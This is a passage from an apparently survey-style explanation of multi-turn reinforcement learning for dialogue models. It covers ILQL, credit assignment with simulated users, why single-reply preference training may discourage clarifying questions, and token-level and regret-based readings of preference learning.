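Other researchers treat a whole reply, rather than a single token, as one action. The horizon can extend to the end of the conversation in both versions, but the agent searches for something good to say in different ways. GPT-2, the model that Snell and colleagues used, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a network can output a Q-value for every possible next token at once. There are far too many possible replies to do the same for them, so a system that evaluates whole replies typically has to write several, estimate the value of each and choose the best.

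The choice of unit also changes the effect of the discount factor, γ. Snell and colleagues used γ = 0.99 with tokens as actions, so a reward that arrives 100 of the agent's tokens later counts for only 37% of its value. This hardly matters if the agent asks questions of five or ten words. But for an assistant that writes replies of 300 tokens, a result one reply ahead would count for about 5%, so an objective that formally covers the whole conversation can still give most of it very little weight.

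### Implicit language Q-learning

NJFun could count what happened in each of its 62 states. When transcripts are the states, almost every state occurs only once, so a network has to estimate Q-values for transcripts it has never seen. Snell and colleagues introduced implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which learns to make these estimates from recorded conversations and their rewards. It uses three networks, each usually starting as a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model.

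One network is trained to imitate the agents in the records. Its probabilities can be written π₀, as in the earlier formulas. A second network takes the transcript as input and estimates values through separate output layers, called heads. A V head gives one number for the whole transcript, the *value* of the state. Two Q heads each give a number for every token that could come next, and training uses the lower of their estimates to guard against overestimation. The third network is a slowly changing copy of the second, which keeps the training targets steady.

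Training adjusts the Q-value of each recorded token towards

r + γ × V(s′)

the reward that followed it plus the discounted value of the next transcript. The training penalty is the ordinary squared error. If users responded to the same words in different ways, the estimate therefore settles at the average.

The V head should give the Q-value of the best next token, as the maximum in the Bellman equation requires. But most of the 50,000 tokens never appeared at that point in the records, and their Q-values are little better than guesses. A maximum over all of them would tend to select the most overestimated one. ILQL instead approximates the maximum over tokens that people really used, with a technique called *expectile regression*. The error in V, compared with the Q-value of a recorded token, is

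weight × (Q − V)²

where the weight is τ if V is too low and 1 − τ if V is too high. With τ = 0.5, both kinds of error count equally and V settles at the average Q-value. With τ = 0.9, an underestimate costs nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes V towards the better tokens. Snell and colleagues also add a term that lowers the Q-values of tokens that the records don't contain.

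To write a reply, ILQL combines the imitating network with the values:

new probability of token a = π₀(a | s) × exp(β × (Q(s, a) − V(s))) / total

The difference Q − V is the *advantage*, which measures how much the value of choosing this token exceeds the value of the state. A token with a positive advantage becomes more likely relative to one with a negative advantage. The formula matches that of the optimal policy in RLHF, except that its exponent contains an estimate of the reward still to come instead of a score for one reply. A larger β also moves the output further from imitation here, whereas in RLHF it keeps the output closer to the original model.

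#### "The movie was" and "The movie wasn't"

Snell and colleagues use film reviews to illustrate why this is useful. Suppose the goal is to write the most positive review possible, and the records contain reviews that start in two ways. Those that begin "The movie was" are usually positive. Most that begin "The movie wasn't" are negative, but the most glowing reviews also begin that way, for example "The movie wasn't just good, it was the best I have seen in years."

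Their illustration has no numbers, so the following ones are invented. A review that begins with "was" always earns 0.6. One that begins with "wasn't" earns 0.1 nine times out of ten and 1.0 the remaining time, and the next token decides which. Ignoring the discount, the value of each opening depends on how the method combines the possible continuations:

| How the method values the next choice | "The movie was" | "The movie wasn't" | Better opening |
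|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the records (τ = 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.19 | "was" |
| Expectile with τ = 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.55 | "was" |
| Expectile with τ = 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.71 | "wasn't" |
| Exact Bellman backup | 0.60 | 1.00 | "wasn't" |

The average is the right value for an agent that will go on to write as people in the records did, while the Bellman backup gives the right value for one that will also make the best choice next time. Expectile regression only approximates the Bellman backup, as the middle rows show. Snell and colleagues tried values of τ up to 0.9, but with these numbers even 0.9 would fail to identify the better opening. The rarer a good continuation is, the closer τ must be to 1.

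An agent should choose "wasn't" only if it can also continue well. Suppose the imitating network gives the two openings equal probability. With exact Q-values and β = 4, the probability of "wasn't" rises to 83%. Once the agent has written "wasn't", the probability of the excellent continuation rises from 10% to 80%. The average reward is then about 0.79, compared with 0.6 from always choosing "was". If the agent picked "wasn't" and then continued like the people in the records, it would average only 0.19.

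The maximum also applies only to the agent's own choices. If a listener's mood determined whether "wasn't" led to 0.1 or 1.0, the word would be worth the average, 0.19, and 1.0 would be an overestimate. The Bellman equation avoids this by averaging over what the environment does and maximising over what the agent does. ILQL separates the two in the same way, using ordinary squared error for Q and the lopsided error for V.

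### What ILQL gained

Snell and colleagues tested ILQL on Visual Dialogue, a game in which the agent asks questions about a picture it cannot see. Another model answers, and a third tries to identify the picture from the conversation. The agent loses a point for each turn in which the third model fails, and the game ends when that model succeeds.

In a second version, the agent loses two more points whenever the other speaker answers "yes" or "no". The strictest version also penalises other uninformative answers, such as "I can't tell". The penalties depend on what the other speaker says, so the agent has to choose questions by the answers they are likely to get. Scores closer to zero are better:

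| Training method | Standard reward | Yes/no penalty | Stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Single-step reinforcement learning | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Imitating only the best dialogues | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Imitating all dialogues | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

ILQL did no better than imitation under the standard reward, because the people in the recorded dialogues had been attempting nearly the same task and left little to improve. The penalties changed the goal but not the dialogues, and imitation then did badly. The dialogues still contained suitable questions, but the agent needed a reward to identify them.

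Most of that improvement came from learning values at all. Under the yes/no penalty, single-step reinforcement learning gained 4.94 of the 5.28 points that separate imitation from ILQL. The penalty arrives with the next answer, so an agent can avoid it by looking one exchange ahead. These results are good evidence that an agent can learn to steer what its partner says, but weaker evidence that it can plan over a long conversation.

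#### Two meanings of "single-step"

In this table, Snell and colleagues use "single-step" to mean one round of policy improvement, not a short horizon. Their single-step method is ILQL with τ = 0.5 and the same discount. It estimates the reward for the rest of the conversation, assuming that the agent continues like the people in the records, and then improves on their behaviour once. Full ILQL repeats the improvement, so that each choice takes into account better choices later. Hong and colleagues instead use "single-step" for the single-reply objective of standard RLHF.

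The film review makes the difference clear, because the whole example takes place inside one reply. Repeated improvement can help even within a single reply. Snell and colleagues also trained agents to write single Reddit comments, with a reward of 10 for a comment that got a positive number of votes and 0 otherwise. Both methods they compared had a horizon of one comment. When trained on real votes, ILQL averaged 9.83 and the single-step method 6.23, according to a model that predicts votes.

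One set of records for Wordle, a game in which the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word, was built to contain the same trap as the film reviews. ILQL valued the route to the goal more highly, while the single-step method preferred the misleading one. The difference shrank on records based on 214,930 human games, where ILQL lost an average of 2.13 points to wrong guesses, compared with 2.23 for the single-step method and 2.61 for imitation. Ordinary records may not contain many examples of the trap.

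Using tokens as actions mainly saved time. In the yes/no game, the token version of ILQL scored −5.57 and took 5.1 seconds per dialogue, while a version that assigned values to whole replies scored −5.89 and took 22.1 seconds. CHAI, an earlier method that also assigned values to whole replies, matched ILQL's score but took 12.1 seconds per dialogue and was more sensitive to its settings.

### Training against simulated users

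ILQL doesn't hold any conversations during training. Hong and colleagues kept that approach but used a language model to generate the training conversations. Several systems from 2026 instead learn *online*, which means that the model holds new conversations during training, usually with a user simulator, and learns from how they turn out.

One example is a system from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, described by Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*. They train a model to telephone restaurants and couriers and persuade them to join paid promotions or bonus schemes. Each simulated user has three to six concerns hidden from the caller, such as a restaurant owner's worry about the cost. The conversation lasts up to 20 turns. The model receives a reward of +1 if the user accepts and −1 if the user refuses, and nothing before that. This setup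 is the hidden-parameter MDP with whole replies as actions and no discount.

A common algorithm for such training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model holds several conversations, here eight, from the same starting point. Each conversation's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, they each get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training then makes every token the model wrote in a successful conversation more likely, and every token it wrote in a failed one less likely.

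This needs no Q-values, but it is crude. If a caller asks an excellent question on turn 3 but ruins the call on turn 12, both actions receive the same negative advantage. Working out which actions deserve credit for a delayed reward is the *credit assignment problem*. Over many calls, the errors in assigning credit should average out, because good questions will appear more often in successful calls than in failed ones. But the number of calls needed grows with the number of turns that might have affected the outcome.

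In simulated calls to restaurants, a model with four billion parameters had an acceptance rate of 20.2% before reinforcement learning, 28.0% after GRPO, and 46.3% with the full method of Zhang, Gao and colleagues. Part of the gain came from assigning credit to individual turns, but a larger part came from using the user's hidden concerns in training. The researchers trained the model to reduce the difference between its probabilities and those it would have given if its input had included the concerns. The deployed model isn't given the concerns, but it has learned to talk as if it had a good idea of them.

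### Which turn earned the reward?

One standard answer to the credit assignment problem is to train a second network to predict the final reward from the transcript so far. If the prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.6 after a turn, that turn probably helped. The Q and V heads in ILQL serve the same purpose. But the second network is still learning when its predictions are used, and their errors can build up over a long conversation.

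Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, tried to limit those errors. They had one model play everyone in a conversation, and another language model judged how well each participant had done by the end. Proximal policy optimisation, the usual algorithm of this type, treats the conversation as one long string of tokens, so its credit estimates become noisier as turns accumulate. Their method first assigned credit to turns, counting each as a single step, and then divided each turn's credit among its tokens. In the first stage, it passed the final reward back through perhaps five turns instead of hundreds of tokens.

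A more direct method would be to compare alternative replies at each turn. A developer could stop a conversation at turn 3, have the model write several replies, and simulate the rest of the conversation from each one. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains why this doesn't scale. Simulated conversations all differ after the first turn, so two replies at turn 3 respond to the same situation only if the developer branches the conversation there. Branching into eight replies at each of ten turns would produce more than a billion conversations.

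They avoid branching by measuring progress after each turn. Their setting is emotional support, and a judge model records how far the simulated user is from having their needs met. The reward for each turn is the reduction in that distance. If the distance starts at 10 and is 9, 9.5 and 4 after the first three turns, the rewards are 1, −0.5 and 5.5. These add up to 6, the total improvement, so without a discount the conversation gets the same score as it would from a single reward for that improvement.

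The second turn made things slightly worse, but it may have been a painful question that made the third turn possible. Zhang, Sun and colleagues therefore combine each turn's immediate reward with the sum of rewards from that turn onwards. This sum is 5 for the second turn, so the turn still gets credit for what followed. They compare each sum with those of other conversations at the same turn number, because the amount of progress still available changes during a conversation.

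This raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on EMPA, a test of emotional support, from 68.9 to 84.2, compared with 73.6 for GRPO. The simulated users and judge used in training were also based on EMPA's design, so the test measures much the same thing that the training rewarded. On EQ-Bench and EmoBench, two other tests of emotional intelligence, the trained model scored only 1.7 points higher than the original.

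Zhang, Gao and colleagues also score the user's willingness to accept during a call. A turn gets positive credit if willingness rose and negative credit if it fell, whether or not the user finally accepted. The final result affects the size of the credit, and a turn that left willingness unchanged gets the same credit as the whole call. Without the training on hidden concerns, this method reached 34.5% acceptance, compared with 28.0% for GRPO.

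Rules written into the simulator determine the willingness number. It rises substantially only when the caller resolves one of the user's concerns, and it falls when the caller makes a listed mistake, such as promising too much. The more the training relies on this number, the more the model learns the designers' theory of persuasion as well as how to get users to agree. Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested their model with six language models playing the user. Acceptance improved with all six, but they varied greatly in how easily they agreed. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, the untrained caller's acceptance rate was close to zero.

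## Why might training on single replies discourage clarifying questions?

A clarifying question helps only once the user answers it, so such questions are the standard test of whether training on single replies limits assistants. Levine observed that ChatGPT seldom asked them, but didn't test why.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, give an example. In May 2024 they asked several models who the highest paid football player was. GPT-4 and Gemini both answered without asking which sport the user meant. GPT-4 named Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema, who play soccer, while Gemini named Joe Burrow, who plays American football.

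### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose that 60% of the people who ask this mean soccer, and that a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. All the numbers in this example are invented. A direct answer about soccer is worth 0.6 on average. A clarifying question takes some of the user's time and patience, which lowers its value by 0.1, but the model then answers correctly 95% of the time. Asking is therefore worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, which is the Q-value of the question.

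A rater who sees only the first reply will probably prefer an answer to a clarifying question. Training on many such choices teaches the model to guess what the user meant instead of asking.

Guessing is sometimes better than asking. On a soccer website, perhaps 90% of users mean soccer, so a direct answer is worth 0.9, while asking is still worth 0.85. With these values, the model should ask only if a direct answer has less than an 85% chance of matching what the user meant. A vague question that leads to the right answer only 65% of the time is worth 0.55, which is less than guessing even in the original case. The survey *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) builds the same trade-off into a general decision problem, in which the agent can stay silent, ask, assist or act at each moment, and asking carries an explicit penalty.

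Showing raters the finished conversation might not be enough. Suppose each rater has one sport in mind and chooses between the two completed exchanges. The 60% who meant soccer would usually get the right answer either way, and would rather not have been asked. Nearly all of the other 40% would prefer the exchange with the question. The direct answer would win about six comparisons in ten, although asking has the higher average value. Raters only pick the exchange they prefer, so their choices don't show that the question delayed the majority by a few seconds but got the minority a correct answer. Developers therefore have to consider how they combine judgements as well as how much of the conversation raters see.

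### Judging a reply after the user has answered

Zhang, Knox and Choi suspected that models guess because raters judge each reply using only the conversation before it. In their alternative, *double-turn preferences*, replies are judged after one more exchange. Several simulated users answer the model's question, and the model then replies to each. Each user expects a particular answer, taken from human annotators. The question's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. A direct answer is scored the same way and wins any tie, to discourage unnecessary questions. In the football example, the question would score about 0.95 and the soccer answer 0.6.

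Zhang and colleagues started with three small models and trained them to imitate clarifying questions written by GPT-4. They then had each model write six questions per query, ranked these by their scores, and used DPO to train the model on the resulting pairs. The test used 1,960 queries from AmbigQA, a dataset of questions that people had typed into Google. Of these, 1,172 were ambiguous, with an average of 3.7 acceptable answers each. The measure, F1, rewards a system for finding all the expected answers without adding wrong ones:

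| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with questions ranked by a single-reply reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, with questions ranked by double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Double-turn preferences beat the single-reply reward model by roughly 4 to 5 points. The method is a useful test of Levine's argument because it still trains on preferences between replies and only extends the horizon by one exchange. The result suggests that developers can get some of the benefit of looking ahead without giving up preference training.

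The experiment is less clean than this design because it changed the source of the scores along with the horizon. The single-reply scores came from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million preferences between all kinds of text, while the double-turn scores came from checking final answers against known ones. Another version used the same two-turn horizon but ranked questions by the probability the model assigned to the expected answers. With Llama 2 it scored 27.2, slightly below the single-reply reward model, so looking ahead didn't guarantee an improvement.

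The systems in the last three rows also ask a question every time, so their scores show which training produces more useful questions, but not which makes a model more willing to ask.

#### Deciding whether to ask

Zhang and colleagues also trained models that could ask a clarifying question or answer. After imitation alone, the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma versions asked about 12%, 40% and 43% of the time. Double-turn training raised all three rates to between 56% and 61%.

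The researchers tested the models' judgement by measuring whether they answered at once when a query had a single meaning and the model's answer would have been correct. The double-turn models beat the best alternative by 1.8, 3.6 and 4.1 points. For Llama 3 and Gemma, however, that alternative was deciding at random whether to ask, at the same overall rate. The models' choices matched human labels of ambiguity only about 54% of the time, compared with 51% or 52% for random choice. Zhang and colleagues argue that their method teaches a model to ask when it can use the reply, which isn't always when a person would call the query ambiguous.

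None of these models learned from single-reply preferences whether to ask or answer. The study therefore doesn't directly test whether such preferences discourage questions, and it presents that explanation as speculation.

Real users may also help less than the simulated ones. A person who searches for an answer doesn't know it yet, but each simulated user had been given the answer it was supposed to want. The researchers discarded simulated users' replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. This may partly explain why asking clarifying questions also helped with unambiguous queries, where Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 with direct answers to 38.3 with double-turn training.

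### How models cope with incomplete requests

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), by Shaikh and colleagues, was among the earlier papers to note that models rarely ask for clarification. "Grounding" is the work people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other.

In a larger study, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into short parts and had a simulated user reveal at most one part per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two every 15 minutes to melting. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once.

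Models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the parts in one message as a list, so splitting the instructions had not removed much information. Early answers seem to be part of the problem. On programming and maths tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when their first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, but it fits the researchers' observation that models kept building on wrong assumptions from their earlier attempts.

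Newer models have had the same trouble. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that GPT-5.2's average across four of these tasks fell from about 91% to 48.5% when the request came in pieces. The average rose to 72.6% when another language model rewrote the conversation as one complete request before GPT-5.2 answered.

The rewriting model didn't ask the user any questions, so much of the loss must come from how GPT-5.2 used information it already had. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) also recovered lost performance without rewarding questions. They trained models to respond to a request given in pieces as the same models would respond to the whole request. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92 to 100% of their single-turn performance. Getting lost in a conversation and failing to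 ask questions are related problems, but solving one may therefore not solve the other.

### How often models ask, and how well

Models can often recognise an ambiguous question and still answer it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of them identified the majority of ambiguous questions when told to look for ambiguity. When told to answer the same questions, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. Su and Cardie suggest that training has taught models to hide what they recognise, because raters reward direct answers. But many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so they were worse at recognising ambiguity than the first result suggests. Being told to answer also gave the models a good reason not to ask for clarification.

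More recent models ask clarifying questions more often, but still in a minority of cases without being prompted. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, which search the web and write long reports, by removing details such as dates, places and technical terms from research queries. When all such details were removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 12.6 to 18.1% of runs, depending on the set of queries. When only one kind of detail was removed, it asked in at most 9.5%.

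When all of the details were missing from the query, the quality of GPT-5.4's answers, judged against the original query, fell by 26% to 65%. One query concerned an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, another agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. The agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a user could receive a well-sourced report on the wrong subject and have little reason to suspect it.

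Models may ask more clarifying questions when they have an explicit way to do so. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models a tool for asking a simulated user questions during office tasks. GPT-5.2 used it in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never used it. On average, the first question came about halfway through the task.

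Asking partway through a task is often too late. In a separate experiment, the researchers supplied missing information at fixed points during tasks. When the missing information was the goal, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.40 if the model never received it, 0.78 if it received it after 10% of the work, and 0.50 after 30%. By 70%, there was no benefit. Missing data sources could be supplied as late as about halfway through. The 95% success rate in the football example therefore applies only if the model asks before it has done much work.

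Some tasks need several questions. Suppose a model is told only that an animal can swim, and the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Learning that it has gills would identify the shark, but learning that it doesn't would leave three candidates. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and others on problems with up to four missing facts. The models detected that something was missing but underestimated how much, and often stopped asking too soon. On the logic problems, they answered correctly when the researchers supplied all the missing facts, so the difficulty was in obtaining those facts. Double-turn preferences cover only one question ahead, so they wouldn't directly train a model to recognize when it has asked enough.

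Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, measured the quality of questions on software tasks. They removed information from 250 reports of software problems. A model then wrote questions, a simulated user answered them from the full report, and a separate agent tried to fix the problem:

| Questions | Average number | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4% |
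| From GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| From Clariti, a model trained to ask | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| None needed, because the agent had the full report | 0 | 41.6% |

GPT-5's questions closed about two thirds of the gap between the incomplete and complete reports. This is good evidence that asking questions can be worthwhile, but the researchers had told the models to ask, so the result doesn't show how often they would ask unprompted. Only 37% of GPT-5's questions were about missing information that the full report contained. Users can usually share an error message, but they may not know the order in which a program's internal components run.

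### Is the short horizon to blame?

If users dislike questions enough, a model that guesses is doing what they want. Liu and colleagues argue that answering early is a rational result of training models to be helpful, and that users typically expect an immediate provisional answer, but they don't measure this expectation. In the football example, guessing is as good as asking only if the question lowers the value of the exchange by 0.35, over a third of the value of a correct answer. That seems high for a short question about which sport the user means, but not for a list of five technical questions.

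The model can also avoid the choice by answering for each sport or by stating its assumption. This works well when there are only a few possible meanings. In three of the four conditions in the study by Wen and colleagues, however, quality fell more when agents stated an assumption than when they ignored the problem. The agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the query was hardest to interpret.

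Raters may also be following instructions to reward complete answers and penalise evasive ones. If so, developers could get more questions by changing the instructions, without extending the horizon. But raters who see only the clarifying question would still have to predict whether it will help. The single-reply reward model in the AmbigQA experiment, which had to make this kind of prediction, improved Llama 2's questions, made little difference to Gemma's and slightly worsened Llama 3's. Different instructions might therefore produce more questions without making them much more useful.

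A prompt can have the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues prompted models to reason about whether a query was ambiguous before responding, Llama 3 and Gemma asked a clarifying question every time. Llama 2 asked 65% of the time, but its F1 score was 15.6, compared with 23.4 when it chose at random. These models are small and old, and GPT-5's results on software problems show that a stronger model can ask useful questions when told to. Deciding whether to ask still seems harder. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that when leading models had to decide this themselves, none recovered more than a fraction of its full-information performance.

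Training on longer tasks doesn't encourage clarifying questions if nobody in the training can answer them. Wen and colleagues also tested DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, two smaller models trained for research that involves many searches. Even with all the details removed, these models asked clarifying questions in no more than 2% of runs. Developers typically train such agents on complete queries, where a question would only waste time.

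A single-reply objective can also teach a model to ask clarifying questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues considered rewarding Clariti for each problem solved, but that would have meant running a software agent after every set of questions. Instead, they measured in advance which kinds of missing information were most closely linked to success. Details of the error ranked first, although the ranking was uncertain. During training, another language model scored each set of questions as soon as Clariti wrote it, based on whether the questions were new, specific to the problem, answerable from the full report, and about information that mattered. Without the answerability check, the agent solved only 24.4% of problems, barely more than with no questions. With all four checks, scoring only the text of the questions was enough for Clariti to match GPT-5, because the researchers had already worked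 out which kinds of questions tend to lead to a solution.

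## Can preferences over replies already contain a long-term goal?

Human raters might work out for themselves which replies tend to lead to a good result, as Clariti's developers did in advance. If a rater prefers a clarifying question because of where it will lead, that preference already contains a judgement about the rest of the conversation. Preference training could then produce goal-directed behaviour without any change to its formula.

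### Planning inside a reply

The standard derivation of DPO treats a whole reply as one action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived the same method with each token as an action.

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a *logit*. It then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities. The best policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with Q-values in the place of logits:

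π\*(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

Here V(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. These are "soft" Q-values, which means that they include the cost of moving away from the original model, and that V(s) is a smoothed version of the maximum over the next tokens. Rearranging the Bellman equation then gives

β × log(π\*(a | s) / π₀(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The left-hand side is the quantity that DPO adjusts. The right-hand side is an advantage, the token's immediate reward plus the change in value it brings. When we sum the advantages over a reply, the intermediate V terms cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. Both replies in a comparison share the same prompt, so its value cancels too, and the training loss is exactly the one DPO already uses.

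The travel agent's three replies show how this assigns credit. Two of them start with a list of three suggestions and differ only in whether reasons follow. With β = 1, tuning raises the probability of starting such a list from 40% to 72%. Starting the list therefore gets a credit of 0.59, the natural logarithm of 72/40, although the reward arrives only when the reply ends. Tuning also raises the probability of adding reasons after the list from 25% to 48%, so adding them gets another 0.64.

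Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues looked for this kind of credit in a model with 2.8 billion parameters that they had trained to summarise Reddit posts. In one summary of a post about a job interview, they changed the offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The model's token-by-token scores changed mainly at these two errors, even though the training comparisons covered only whole summaries. They also tried beam search, which keeps several partial summaries and looks for the most probable complete one. If the theory is right, this is a search for high reward. Keeping five candidates raised the win rate by 10 to 15%, but keeping more produced far longer and worse summaries.

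This is reasonable evidence that preference training can teach a model to prepare for the end of its own reply. The mathematical result is weaker evidence about goals than it may seem, because it covers every language model. Any set of logits gives the optimal soft Q-values for some reward. Even a model trained only to imitate internet text has such a reward, although it might be a very strange one.

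#### What happens when the user speaks

In this derivation, each token leads to exactly one next state, and both texts in a comparison start from the same prompt and finish in an end state with a value of zero. In ordinary preference data, that end state is the end of the reply. V is therefore zero once the travel agent has asked its question, whatever the customer says next.

Developers could instead apply the formula to complete conversations, with the user's words in between. The credit for a reply should then depend on the average value of everything the user might say next, but the record contains only what one user said. So the values no longer cancel, and the sum includes a term for luck. For example, an agent could win a comparison because its customer mentioned the children and the heat without being asked. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues leave conversations to future work. Their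 result makes generation sequential within a reply but doesn't extend the horizon past the user's next turn.

### When a preference measures an advantage

Raters can consider later consequences that the training formula leaves out. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think that people choosing between recordings of actions consider where the actions lead as well as the reward each recording contains. Most developers assume that people choose the recording with more reward.

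In one example from Knox and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid and receives a reward of −1 for every step. Two recordings each show two steps, so the total reward in each is −2. In one recording the agent is on the best route, while in the other its choices will make its final total 4 lower than it could have been. Knox and colleagues expect readers to prefer the efficient route, although both recordings show the same reward.

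On this account, people choose by *regret*, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available, assuming the best possible actions afterwards. Regret is the negative of the optimal advantage, which is 0 for the best action and negative for every worse one.

The numbers from the football question in the last section show what difference this makes:

| First reply | Reward from this reply alone | Q-value | Optimal advantage |
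|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about soccer | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.25 |
| Ask which sport | −0.1 | 0.85 | 0 |

If raters judge by the reward from the reply alone, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that they choose the direct answer 67% of the time. If they judge by the optimal advantage, it predicts that they choose the question 56% of the time. In both cases, the developer collects choices between single replies and fits the same kind of reward model. In the second case, the number the developer calls a reward is an advantage, and the reply with the highest advantage is the best reply for the conversation as a whole.

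Knox and colleagues point out that standard RLHF treats a conversation as a series of unrelated decisions, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0. This makes a model short-sighted if it is trained on an ordinary reward, but does no harm if it is trained on optimal advantages, because the best reply in every state then scores 0 and later turns add nothing. They argue that the training of ChatGPT and Llama 2 makes more sense if the learned scores are read as optimal advantages, because ignoring the future then needs no justification. The code would be the same under either reading.

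The interpretation starts to matter when a developer adds up the scores over a conversation, because comparisons between replies don't determine which score counts as zero. If the best reply at each turn scored 0.2 instead of 0, longer conversations would collect more reward and the model would learn to keep people talking, whereas at −0.2 it would learn to finish early. Knox and colleagues found a similar problem in small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They compared always taking the top-scoring action with treating the scores as rewards to accumulate. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those, a bias towards or against ending the task explained which did better.

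### Do raters really look ahead?

The advantage reading requires raters to foresee a reply's consequences and to assume that the assistant will act well afterwards. The assistant must then do so. Knox and colleagues cite earlier work in which regret explained a set of human choices better than the reward within each recording did. But their new experiments use simulated preferences in grid worlds, so they don't show that people who rate chatbots meet these conditions.

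#### Foreseeing the consequences

Shani and colleagues tested something close to this with a teacher and a simulated student. In one version, a language model was told to compare two possible replies by the teacher according to their effect on the whole conversation. In another, it compared two finished conversations. They trained teachers on each kind of judgement with RLHF, and Gemini Ultra then compared the resulting lessons. The teacher trained on finished conversations won 55% of comparisons when both models had 770 million parameters, and 82% when both had 3 billion.

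Telling a judge to look ahead was therefore a poor substitute for showing it what happened. It still helped, since teachers trained on single replies beat teachers trained only by imitation in 79% of comparisons at the smaller size and 71% at the larger. Human experts might foresee more than these judges, which were language models from 2024 or earlier. Double-turn preferences, which Knox also worked on, don't require the judge to look ahead, because the user answers before anyone scores the question.

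#### Assuming good play

A rater's preference between replies can depend on how they imagine the assistant continuing the conversation. The optimal advantage is defined by assuming that every later reply will be the best possible, but a rater who knows the assistant well may imagine its usual replies instead. Their preference then measures the advantage under the current policy, which supports one round of improvement, like the single-step method that Snell and colleagues compared with ILQL.

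Shani and colleagues also had the current teacher continue the lesson from each of the two replies and compared how the lessons ended, so the judge no longer had to predict anything. A smaller judge, Flan-T5, preferred the resulting teacher to the one trained on predicted effects only 48.5% of the time. RLHF on finished conversations beat it in 59% of comparisons. One likely reason, they suggest, is that the estimates of each reply's effect go out of date, because they are based on how the old teacher would have continued and training keeps changing the teacher.

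#### Playing well afterwards

Even a perfect rater can recommend a reply that the assistant isn't skilled enough to follow up well. In the football example, an assistant that often misuses the user's answer would do better to guess than to ask. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues found large losses in performance when users supplied information over several turns, so this problem is realistic. A KL penalty makes it worse because the tuned model keeps some probability on weaker replies at every later turn.

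The advantage reading shows that a single-reply formula need not produce a short-sighted assistant. But it requires the raters, rather than the algorithm, to plan ahead by predicting what both the user and a still-changing model will do. If training on single replies did make ChatGPT reluctant to ask questions, the raters' failure to make those predictions would explain it at least as well as the formula does.

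### Comparing whole conversations

Raters who compare complete conversations can see what a reply led to, so they don't have to predict it. Shani and colleagues give the example of a seller who opens with a price that is too high. On its own, the reply looks like a mistake, but it may be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale.

The paper's main method, multi-turn preference optimisation, looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against any alternative, after allowing for the KL penalty. It doesn't convert the comparisons into a reward using the Bradley-Terry model, because that model gives each conversation a fixed strength and so cannot represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The current model holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates the probability that one is better than the other. The Q-value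 of a reply is then the expected probability that the finished conversation will beat one produced by a rival policy, minus the KL penalties along the way.

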